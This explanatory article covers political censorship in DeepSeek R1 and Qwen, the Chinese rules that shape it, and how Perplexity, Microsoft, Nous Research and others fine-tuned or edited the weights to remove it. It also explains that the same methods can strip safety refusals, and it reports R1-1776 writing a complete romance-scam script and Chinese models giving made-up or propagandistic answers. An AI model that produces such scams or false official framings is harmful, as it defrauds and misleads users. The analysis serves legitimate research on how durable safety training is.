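# Decensoring and recensoring of DeepSeek R1 and other open-weight models

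## What open weights are and how censorship gets into a model

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It rivalled the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek published its weights, the 671 billion numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore change R1 and run it without DeepSeek's servers. Users soon noticed that when asked about Taiwan, Xi Jinping or the Tiananmen protests of 1989, R1 repeats the Chinese government's position or declines to answer.

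Decensoring changes an open-weight model so that it answers questions its developer trained it to avoid or answer with a script. Companies and hobbyists have published decensored versions of R1 and other Chinese models since 2025, including R1-1776 from the American search company Perplexity. Recensoring makes a model, sometimes a Western one, follow content rules that its original developer did not train into it. Both are possible because anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. How much this training can change a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to answer in certain ways, matters both to firms that want a Chinese model without Chinese political content rules and to developers who hope their safety training will last after they publish the weights.

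### How a model gets its habits

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its weights until it predicts well how a text continues. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently behave like an assistant. In post-training, which is much smaller, they show the model examples of good answers and reward answers that people or other models rate highly. This teaches the model how to reply and what to refuse. A reasoning model such as R1 also learns at this stage to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

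Political leanings can come in at either stage, and evidence on which one matters more is limited. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, most of which came out left of centre. Five base models did not, but they answered so incoherently that he called this result inconclusive. He also fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Modest amounts of data were enough to move it to the positions he had picked on the political spectrum.

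Fine-tuning is the main tool for both decensoring and recensoring because it costs a small fraction of what pre-training does. Even so, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of R1's censorship, reports that post-training a model of R1's size is too expensive for a university laboratory. Many people therefore work with smaller versions, made by distillation or quantization. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek made six smaller models this way, from roughly 800,000 samples. Quantization keeps the same model but stores its weights at lower numerical precision, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the weights slightly, though its purpose is not to alter the model's opinions.

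### Weights and filters

A developer can stop a chatbot from discussing a subject at several stages. Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, sort these into data selection, post-training, and controls in the application, such as hidden instructions to the model or a filter for banned words. In their account, controls at later stages are cheaper but easier to get round. Data selection and post-training shape the weights themselves, so their effects are present in every copy of an open-weight model. Application controls stay on the developer's server and are not part of the download.

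Asking a model the same questions on its company's platform and outside it helps separate censorship by filters from censorship in the weights. In early 2024 Yu, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, did this with Chinese models on the companies' own platforms and on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where the Chinese keyword filters do not apply. Qianwen and Baichuan often gave different political answers on the two platforms. For example, Qianwen defended mocking national leaders as free speech on Hugging Face, but on its Chinese platform it made the answer depend on the type of regime. DeepSeek's model took the Party line on both. A fourth model, Yi, seemed uncensored to Yu, but she could test it only on Hugging Face. The test was small, with seven statements and a few open questions, and Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed themselves when she asked again, so DeepSeek's consistency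 is the firmer finding. It also casts doubt on the claim in *R1dacted* that R1 was, to its authors' knowledge, the first model with such censorship in its weights, since Yu had seen something similar in an earlier DeepSeek model a year before.

Filters can account for nearly all the censorship a user sees. Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on their own hardware. They asked it 10,030 questions that R1 censors and counted 13 clear refusals. The official web version of the same model was far stricter, but they give no figure for it.

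It is harder to tell where censorship happens when a researcher can reach a model only through the developer's API, the interface over which programs send it requests. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. For 12 topics (1.9%), they received either an error message reading "Content Exists Risk" (four times) or a blank reply (eight times). The error message almost certainly came from a filter in front of the model. For another 72 topics, about 11%, R1's visible reasoning discussed the subject, but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Training could have caused this, or some step on DeepSeek's servers between reasoning and answer. As Qiu and colleagues point out, DeepSeek's technical report does not settle which. An outsider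 cannot determine this over an API and would have to test the downloaded weights.

### What Chinese law requires

The central legal text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, put the measures into force with six other agencies on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities.

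Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The April 2023 draft required every provider to undergo an assessment before offering its service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final version narrowed that duty and does not mention timing in Article 17. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, nonetheless describe the procedure as one that companies must complete before release, and report from CAC statistics that 238 services completed it in 2024.

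The assessment's requirements are public. When R1 came out, the guide was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A provider assesses itself or hires an assessor, and submits the report with its filing. It must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 risks, the first of which is incitement to subvert state power, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31. The provider also needs two other banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and may refuse at most 5% of a sample from the second. The second bank must include questions on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

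These thresholds partly explain why the censorship is in the weights and why it takes the form it does. The 90% rule applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't meet it by adding a keyword filter on the server. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics fails the 5% limit. The model therefore has to answer questions about the political system without harming the nation's image, and the obvious solution is to train it to give the official answer. This is an inference from the thresholds, but R1's behaviour fits it closely.

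The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that grew out of the 2024 document, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% minimum for raw output and suggests "safety fine-tuning" as a way to meet it. Models that run on a user's own device must also have a local keyword check of their output. DeepSeek is listed among the organisations that drafted the standard. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, find it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are.

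None of the Measures' 24 articles mentions publishing a model's weights. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese models before release, which goes further than Article 2 does. The text does not seem to cover a company that uploads a model to Hugging Face and runs no service in China, although Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers services through programmable interfaces "and other means", which a regulator could interpret broadly. Under the 2024 document, a company that builds a public service on someone else's model must choose one on file with the regulator, so developers who want Chinese firms to adopt their open models have a reason to make the weights compliant. DeepSeek also runs its own chatbot, and publishing the weights it already has is cheaper than training a second set for foreigners.

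### How R1 behaves

Naseh and colleagues distinguish between global and local censorship. Global censorship covers refusals that R1 shares with other developers' models, such as refusals to help with explosives or hacking. Local censorship covers what R1 withholds and the other models do not. The only relevant set of prompts they could find, 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, was a poor test of local censorship because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many were harmful requests in a Chinese setting.

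They therefore built their own set of questions. China Digital Times, a bilingual news organisation, keeps an archive of articles that censors have deleted from the Chinese internet. From 1,965 of these articles and other material on its site, the researchers derived 96 categories of sensitive subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these subjects. The researchers found far more questions written by people by filtering two public datasets of Reddit and Twitter posts, each with about 85 million entries. They then dropped every question that any of three American models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept only those that R1 censored. That left about 10,030 English questions, 45.1% from Reddit, 44.6% from Twitter and 10.3% from GPT-4o.

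R1 normally reasons at length before it answers, but on these questions it skipped the reasoning. In 97.3% of cases it gave a scripted answer, a stock reply that praised China or repeated the official line, and in 2.7% it refused outright. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had been Chinese territory since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. R1 refused machine-written questions more often (7.8%) than those from Twitter (1.0%). The researchers saw no censorship when they had R1 summarise or translate sensitive articles.

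The prompt set cannot show how often R1 censors because it includes only questions that R1 censored, which makes the rate for English 100% by construction. About 1,030 of GPT-4o's 1,164 questions passed both filters, so R1 censored at least about 88% of them. For a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and kept all of them. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The Great Leap Forward was among the least censored, at 66.67%.

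They also translated the 10,030 questions into three other languages and had GPT-4.1 classify R1's replies.

| Language | Share of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored |
|---|---|
| English | 100% (by construction) |
| Chinese | 99.57% |
| Korean | 81.34% |
| Farsi | 61.16% |

The questions were chosen because R1 censored them in English, so the rate in any other language could only be the same or lower. The results therefore don't show that R1 is strictest in English. The gap between Chinese and Farsi is more interesting, because the questions weren't chosen for either language. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how much attention each language got in the censorship training, which is plausible, but they could not check it.

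### 145 questions to nine models

To compare censorship across companies and countries, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2 and three of GPT) in 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They held 100 conversations with each model, asking every question once per conversation in random order.

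On Chinese-language prompts, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate for any American model was 2.8%. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers were generally shorter. They were also more often "completely inaccurate", meaning they missed the key components of the right answer. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate in about 22% of cases, against 6 to 10% for the American models. Some of these answers disputed the question, some avoided it, and some were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

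Differences in training data or engineering skill could produce such gaps without any censor, so Pan and Xu test for both. If Chinese-language data were the cause, Chinese models should refuse mainly in Chinese. They did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the difference was small next to the gap between Chinese and American models. The second test uses 30 questions, out of the 145, about subjects the state lets people discuss. A model that is merely weak should do badly on these too, but the gap between the two groups shrank considerably. This is the best evidence in the study that somebody chose which subjects to censor. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the Measures took effect, also refused least, though its academic origins might explain that equally well.

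Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals, and their study design could not show it. They queried the models through APIs, so their figures reflect both the weights and any filters the companies ran. The study is therefore good evidence of the responses users of Chinese models get, but weaker evidence of how the models respond when someone downloads the weights and runs them.

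### Refusal, official framing and accuracy

These studies all use the term censorship but count different things. Refusal, where the model declines or returns nothing, is the easiest to count. Pan and Xu detect it with a list of stock phrases and a limit of 100 characters. Official framing means that the answer takes the government's side. To recognise it, a person or another language model acting as judge has to read the answer. Factual accuracy depends on whether the statements are true and the key facts are present.

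A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. R1 typically doesn't refuse questions about Taiwan, and a test that looked only for refusals would pass it on nearly all of *R1dacted*'s prompts. BaiChuan refused most often of the nine models, yet its rate of complete inaccuracy was only 8.32%, in the same range as the American models', perhaps because a model that declines hard questions has fewer chances to get them wrong. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a case of framing without refusal, in which DeepSeek fully answered a question about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province and in doing so supported suppressing the parents' protests and justified limits on press coverage.

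The choice of measure can greatly change the censorship rate a study reports. *R1dacted* and the API audit by Qiu and colleagues both tested R1 on subjects from the China Digital Times archive. *R1dacted* found censorship rates above 90% in most categories, while the audit found problems in about 13% of topics. The prompts must explain part of the difference, since one study asked direct questions and the other invited comment. But the audit also counted an answer as suppressed only if it contained none of the topic's keywords, so a Party-line reply that named the subject passed as normal, whereas *R1dacted* would count it as censored. The rates in *R1dacted* combine refusals with scripted answers, and such a combined rate means little without the list of questions. It also doesn't measure accuracy, and training a model to stop refusing does not by itself teach it what happened.

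### Is safety training the same thing?

Wang and Göksel argue that alignment, training a model to behave as its makers intend, is censorship. This follows almost automatically from their definition of censorship as any intentional suppression of content by states or companies. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and most alignment research consists of ways to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Their main argument is that these methods work the same way whether the unwanted output is a bomb recipe or an account of Tiananmen. China's rules support this, since the 2024 document lists subversion, terrorism and pornography together as risks and applies one test to all of them.

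The usual reply accepts the mechanism but distinguishes rules by who agrees with them. Developers everywhere refuse to help with child abuse material or attacks on computer systems, and hardly anyone objects, whereas the rule about Taiwan belongs to one government. *R1dacted* uses this idea to separate global from local censorship, but the test is rough. In practice, "global" meant that at least one of three American models had flagged a question, and a rule isn't right just because three American models share it. Pan and Xu instead define censorship as restrictions that companies apply under government compulsion. The two criteria can give different answers. Wang and Göksel imagine a United States in which ChatGPT refuses to help with abortion care because the request is illegal. If the law required that refusal, it would be censorship from the start by Pan and Xu's definition, but by the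 other criterion it would become ordinary global censorship once enough developers complied.

Wang and Göksel concede that censorship is not always objectionable and that where to draw the boundary is a political question, so much of this dispute is about whether to use the word "censorship". The technical part of their claim matters either way. If developers use the same kind of training to produce the refusal to help with weapons and the speech about Taiwan, then anyone with the weights can try to remove either one with the same tools, without needing others to agree on which rule was good.

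## Developers' own reports of removing the censorship

Developers were retraining Chinese open-weight models to answer political questions before R1 came out. In June 2024 Leonard Lin spent a weekend testing Qwen 2, which Alibaba had just released, and Willison (2024) summarised his findings in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. Small differences in wording changed the political position of the model's answers. When Lin asked for the political status of Taiwan, the model replied that Taiwan had never been a country, but when he asked it to tell him about Taiwan, it described a place that had governed itself since 1949. On the same questions, it refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu later found the opposite pattern in four other Chinese models, so the direction of the gap seems to depend on the model.

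Lin also tried some of the Dolphin models, which other developers made by fine-tuning Qwen 2, and noticed little or no Chinese political training left in them. Willison doesn't say how many questions Lin asked, so this is more an impression than a measurement. The best-known decensored release came eight months later, and its maker published figures.

### Retraining R1 on 40,000 prompts

Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025, a month after R1. The company wanted to use R1's reasoning but considered the censorship an obstacle. eWeek's *Perplexity 1776 Model Fixes DeepSeek-R1’s “Refusal to Respond to Sensitive Topics”* describes one of its examples. When Perplexity asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial forecast. R1-1776 gave a detailed analysis that included the risk of Chinese export bans, tariffs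 or cyberattacks against American firms.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made the new model. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity's team built a classifier to recognise text about those topics in many languages. The team selected 40,000 prompts that the classifier rated as sensitive with high confidence, and discarded any that contained personal information. For each remaining prompt, they produced a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style. They then fine-tuned R1 on these pairs of prompts and answers.

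Accounts differ on where Perplexity's prompts came from. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* says they came from users and had previously triggered censored responses, while eWeek writes that Perplexity curated prompts to elicit such responses. Real users ask indirect questions like the one about Nvidia, which would probably be less common in a list written to trigger censorship. A model trained on user prompts should therefore handle ordinary use better.

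The answers were harder to get than the prompts. R1 skips its reasoning on sensitive questions, so Perplexity had no R1 reasoning to copy on these subjects. Training on answers alone would have risked teaching the model to keep skipping its reasoning, and Perplexity wanted R1 because it reasons. According to The Decoder, Perplexity described finding accurate and well-reasoned answers as one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose exactly where it got them. That is the most serious gap in what Perplexity has published, because R1-1776 learned these answers in place of the official line.

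The data set Perplexity used to remove R1's censorship was small compared with the one DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, which had 20 times as many samples.

To test the model, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers, then rated how likely each model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" reply, as Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, puts it. Perplexity did not specify how it combined the human and machine ratings. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives the results for six models:

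| Model | Share of sensitive prompts that the model censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | about 5% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | about 1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0% |
| R1-1776 | 0% |

The figure for o3-mini helps show what Perplexity's test measures. With its reasoning effort set higher, the same model refused most of the existing prompt set that Naseh and colleagues rejected, because many of those prompts were harmful requests. Perplexity's set evidently contains few such requests, so a low score on it reflects political openness rather than a willingness to help with anything.

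The zero censorship rate Perplexity reported for R1-1776 may not hold for subjects outside the training data. If a model censors none of 1,000 questions, its true rate on questions of that kind is probably below 0.3%. But Perplexity chose the subjects for training, and its test also covered frequently censored topics, so the two sets probably share many subjects. A model could pass by learning those subjects and still give scripted answers on others. A stricter test would ask only about subjects kept out of the training data.

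To check whether the training had damaged the model, Perplexity also compared R1-1776 with R1 on four public benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading comprehension), MATH-500 (mathematics) and AIME 2024 (mathematics). The scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on the first three. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 80.96% and R1-1776 scored 79.8%. That gap is about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test, and two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by that much.

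Perplexity concluded that decensoring R1 "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". Microsoft later reported in *MAI-DS-R1*, the model card for its own version of R1, that Perplexity's R1-1776 had a "significant regression" on a set of school-level maths problems in Chinese. Perplexity's four benchmarks are all in English, so they could not have detected this. Microsoft had a rival model to promote, but both sets of weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the comparison.

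### Loosening political limits while tightening others

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025. In the announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe a more automated process than Perplexity's. They collected and filtered keywords on blocked topics, turned each keyword into several questions, and translated the questions into other languages. They then generated answers and chains of reasoning with DeepSeek R1 and Microsoft's internal models. This produced about 350,000 examples, almost nine times as many as Perplexity had.

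Hassan and colleagues had R1 help write uncensored answers. R1 does not censor every kind of task, as its summaries and translations of sensitive articles showed, but the researchers do not explain how they kept the official line out of the answers it supplied.

Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 and R1-1776 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, on topics that R1 had blocked. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of them and R1-1776 to 99.1%, a difference of about seven prompts. The summary in Microsoft's model card gives 99.3% as the share that MAI-DS-R1 blocked, but the card's definition of the measure shows that this is an error. Microsoft also reports that MAI-DS-R1 did 2.2 times as well as R1, which would mean that R1 responded to about 45% of the prompts.

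This figure is strange because Hassan and colleagues define the measure as the share of "previously blocked" prompts that a model now answers, so R1 ought to score close to zero. Perhaps R1 answered some prompts on a second attempt that it had refused on the first. Yu saw similar reversals from Qianwen and Baichuan in 2024. Or Microsoft may have chosen topics that R1 tends to block, without checking that R1 blocked every question about them. The prompts also cover much more than Tiananmen and Taiwan, since one of the post's examples is a request for the pros and cons of population control.

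For its second measure, satisfaction, Microsoft had an internal language model score the relevance of each answer from 0 to 4 against a set of guidelines. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1-1776 and 2.1 times as high as R1. Because the scale stops at 4, R1-1776 cannot have averaged more than about 3.1, or R1 more than about 1.9. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1-1776 lost points for "templated responses" that are factual but sometimes not very relevant. The difference is not obvious in their example on population control, where both models list pros, cons and key considerations and conclude that any policy should put rights or empowerment ahead of coercion.

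Microsoft chose the prompts, supplied the judge and made the winning model, so the size of the gap is somewhat suspect. The measure is still an improvement on response rate, because two models that answer nearly every question can differ greatly in the quality of their answers.

The larger difference between the two releases is that Microsoft also trained its model on 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests. These came from Tulu 3, a public collection of post-training data, and made up about a quarter of all the examples Microsoft used. Microsoft then tested R1, R1-1776 and its own model, MAI-DS-R1, on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether a model will produce harmful material. The requests covered subjects such as chemical and biological threats, cybercrime, harassment and copyright violations. A publicly available classifier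 checked each model's reasoning and final answer for harmful content. MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful output less than half as often as either of the other two models.

In the post's sample answers, R1 and R1-1776 both reproduced the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", whereas MAI-DS-R1 refused on copyright grounds and offered a summary. When Microsoft asked for a romance scam script, R1 described the tactics under a heading about recognising them. R1-1776 wrote a script that ran from the first message on a dating app to the request for money, with replies for a victim who becomes suspicious. MAI-DS-R1 refused and suggested ways to prevent such fraud.

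In one round of training, Microsoft loosened DeepSeek's limits on political subjects and tightened the limits on crime and copyright. This fits Wang and Göksel's argument that the same methods can both loosen and tighten limits. It also shows that a developer can remove political censorship without making the model more permissive in other respects, provided the training data includes examples of what the model should still refuse. Microsoft could have used the same method to do the reverse.

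Microsoft warns in the model card for MAI-DS-R1 that the model may produce politically sensitive content, for example about Chinese governance or historical events, that could conflict with local law. Microsoft leaves compliance to whoever operates the model.

### Changing the weights without new answers

Perplexity and Microsoft removed the censorship by training R1 on many better answers. Two other companies claim to have removed it by modifying its weights more directly.

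In 2025, Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that works on quantum computing, announced R1 Slim, a compressed version of R1. Futurism's *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* describes the model, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. The company compressed R1 using tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that represents a very large grid of numbers as smaller linked grids. This lets Multiverse find and discard the parameters that contribute least to the model's performance. R1 Slim is 55% smaller than R1, and the company reports "minimal accuracy loss". Multiverse argues that DeepSeek's own distilled models are cheaper to run but do not fully match the original.

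Multiverse claims that the same process can remove "specific learned behaviors, such as censorship". Its evidence is a handful of answers. Its model, R1 Slim, discussed the dangers of concentrated power when asked about the constitutional amendment that removed Xi Jinping's term limits, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and about Xi's supposed resemblance to Winnie the Pooh. Futurism reports no censorship rate before or after. It is unclear whether the censorship disappeared as a by-product of the compression or whether Multiverse located and deliberately removed it. The first would be surprising, since DeepSeek put effort into this behaviour and a method that discards unimportant parameters ought to keep it. A few sample answers cannot settle the question, and R1 Slim is the weakest evidence among these releases.

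Futurism also says that Chinese censorship may already have affected much of the models' training text, so some facts may be missing from the models altogether. Retraining faces this problem too.

According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), the Israeli cybersecurity startup Hirundo tested a Qwen model on 500 prompts across 15 topics, then edited its weights to produce what it calls a "Westernized" version. Hirundo reported that the share of answers containing "censorship, propaganda-aligned framing or political bias" fell from 89.8% before the edit to 2.8% after it.

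When CBS News questioned Qwen, the model denied that there were forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China and spoke of "vocational skills education and training centers". It often refused questions about Tiananmen and reminded the user to comply with the law. In reply to a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, it told the user to be respectful and suggested asking about China's development. Hirundo's measure counts official lines, refusals and deflections like these as failures.

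Hirundo contrasts its weight editing with attempts to remove the bias by giving the model new rules, which the model often ignores. But the weights behind an unwanted behaviour are hard to find, and a careless edit could damage something else, because "everything in a model is entangled with a lot of other things," Hirundo's chief executive, Ben Luria, told CBS News. He says the edited model largely keeps its abilities in reasoning, coding, mathematics and following instructions, but CBS News gives no scores to support this.

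Such work has a commercial purpose because Western companies already use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb has said that its customer service chatbot relies heavily on Qwen, and Uber Eats has built its search and delivery functions on the same model family. Hirundo says it aims to make such models safer for Western enterprises to deploy.

### Retraining Qwen "to reinforce Western values"

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, according to Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia*. The Apache 2.0 licence allows others to modify and redistribute the model. It has 27 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as R1, which puts retraining it within reach of far more people.

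Nous Research, an AI laboratory in Texas, retrained a Qwen model as Arete-27B. The fullest account is on the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* ("Chinese AI model Qwen has begun to orient itself towards Western values after an upgrade"). Nous fine-tuned the model in two passes over about 52.8 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. It then tested the model on 803 prompts in seven categories: freedom of speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. The share of answers with unwanted content fell from 22% to 1%, the same level as the Western models Nous tested. The average score for factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale.

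The first result suggests that Nous removed nearly all of the censorship, while the second suggests that the new model's answers are still mediocre, though better than before. One likely reason for the difference is that a small model can more easily learn to stop repeating the official line than learn what happened in each case, particularly if its pre-training left gaps. Hard questions would also lower the score of any model this size. Nous does not claim to have removed every such tendency from Qwen.

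Nous used Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, for the fine-tuning, presumably to write the training answers. Nous had planned to use an Nvidia model but found that it also leaned towards Chinese positions.

Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* (2026) reports that Arete-27B also kept its ability to carry out tasks as an agent. Nous concludes from this that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." Nous also claims that the bias in Chinese models is a thin layer applied late in training, but its test of answers cannot establish this on its own.

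A hobbyist had less success with the same model. The card for *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The hobbyist trained it with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Of the test's 29 questions, 18 measured truthfulness about the Chinese Communist Party. The unmodified Qwen3.8-27B passed 10 of those 18, and with the adapter it passed 12. The previous version, Qwen3.6, passed all 18 after training on the same data. Qwen3.8 also passed 12 when the hobbyist attached an adapter trained on Qwen3.6 without further training, so training on the newer model gained nothing over reusing the old adapter.

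On at least nine of the 29 questions, including ones about the Tiananmen crackdown, the deposed party leader Zhao Ziyang, Hong Kong's national security law and Falun Gong, the model scored zero on all three attempts both before and after training. A 29-question test by one person is weak evidence against Nous's much larger one, but it suggests that the model matters as well as the data, and that a training recipe that works on one generation of Qwen may fail on the next. Nous's slogan holds for what a laboratory did with tens of millions of tokens, but the hobbyist's result is a reason to doubt that just any fine-tune will work.

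### How the same model gets different censorship rates

The table shows the share of answers that each developer's test counted as censored or otherwise unacceptable. Each developer built its own test, so the rates are not comparable.

| Release | Original model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 | DeepSeek R1 | over 1,000 prompts on frequently censored topics | about 85% | 0% |
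| MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek R1 | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics R1 blocked | about 55% (worked out from Microsoft's ratio) | 0.7% |
| Hirundo's edited model | a Qwen model | 500 prompts on 15 topics | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 prompts in seven categories of values | 22% | 1% |
| BigBubba adapter | Qwen3.8-27B | 18 questions on restricted subjects | 44% | 33% |

The unmodified Qwen3.8-27B fails 22% of the time on Nous's test and 44% of the time on the hobbyist's 18 questions. The Qwen model Hirundo tested fails almost 90% of the time. CBS News does not specify which version that was, so part of the gap may come from the model, but differences between the tests alone could produce a gap as large.

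Suppose that a model censors 90% of questions about subjects the Chinese state restricts and 1% of all other questions. If a share *s* of a test's questions concerns restricted subjects, the model's overall rate on the test is

90% × *s* + 1% × (1 − *s*).

If every question concerns a restricted subject, *s* is 1 and the test result is 90%. If about 24% of the questions do, the result is 22%, even though the model behaves identically. A 24% share would mean that about 190 of the 803 prompts in Nous's test touched on restricted subjects. That is a guess about the make-up of the test, but a plausible one, because a Chinese model has no obvious reason to refuse a question about data protection or the environment unless the question involves the Chinese government.

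Dilution also affects the rate after training. One per cent of 803 answers is about eight. If all eight were answers to the 190 restricted questions, Arete-27B would fail on about 4% of those, slightly more than the 2.8% for Hirundo's edited model on Hirundo's own test. The lower overall rate of 1% is therefore no reason to prefer Nous's method.

The tests also measure different things. Hirundo counts refusals, official framing and political bias. Nous's measure is the share of answers that contain propaganda, according to Cybernews, or restrictions, according to the account on iXBT. If a plain refusal does not count as propaganda, Nous's rate leaves out some answers that Hirundo's would include. Microsoft's rate measures only whether the model responded, and its separate satisfaction score measures the quality of the answer.

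Comparing a model before and after on the same test avoids most of these problems, since the questions and the judge stay the same. All four companies that published rates show a large fall, and only a very bad judge could produce a drop from 85% to zero by mistake. But the companies chose the questions, ran the tests and stood to gain from a good result. Their figures are good evidence that the models changed a great deal on the subjects the companies worked on, but weaker evidence of change on subjects they did not think of.

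### How much data it took

Nous regards the cost of its fine-tuning as insignificant next to that of pre-training, and the token counts support this. Alibaba reported pre-training Qwen3, the generation it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Nous used 52.8 million, or roughly one for every 680,000 of those. Qwen3.8 may have been pre-trained on a different amount, but even at 10 trillion tokens, which another developer reports for its smaller open-weight models, the ratio would be about one to 190,000.

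Comparing Nous's token count with that of pre-training makes decensoring look easier than it is. If Nous is right, Alibaba taught the model most of its political behaviour in post-training, which itself uses far fewer tokens than pre-training. A fairer comparison would be with the tokens Alibaba used to train the model's political answers. Token counts also leave out the work of choosing the examples. Before training, Perplexity needed experts on Chinese censorship, a multilingual classifier and a source of reliable answers with reasoning.

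Computing costs also depend on the size of the model. Retraining a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which takes up about 56 gigabytes, has become cheap. Retraining the largest models takes little data but still requires expensive hardware, and both developers who retrained the full R1 are well-funded companies.

### Does decensoring only swap one slant for another?

Critics raised this objection on R1-1776's Hugging Face page soon after the model's release. In the discussion thread *Ethical issue(s)*, Deng0111 wrote that trying to define something controversial "is itself a bias". Another comment accused Perplexity of turning open models into "ideological propaganda weapons" by removing their censorship. Someone replied that the events of 1989 and the Great Leap Forward had happened, and that the critics were hiding them only from themselves.

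Critics in the thread responded to that reply by accepting that the events took place but objecting to who decided how to describe them. One comment argued that a small foreign team that knows nothing about Chinese history should not retrain a model with Wikipedia and CNN as its historical sources. Nobody outside Perplexity can tell whether the company used those sources. If Perplexity had published its 40,000 prompts and answers, historians could have read them and argued over particular entries.

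The strength of the objection depends on the question. Whether Chinese soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 is a matter of fact, and a model that answers it has not taken on a Western slant. A model that stops calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist has become more accurate. Whether Taiwan should be independent is a political question, and a model that once repeated Beijing's position could instead set out the competing claims or repeat Washington's position. Perplexity's test counts only evasive or sanitised answers, so a partisan answer would pass if it was open and fluent.

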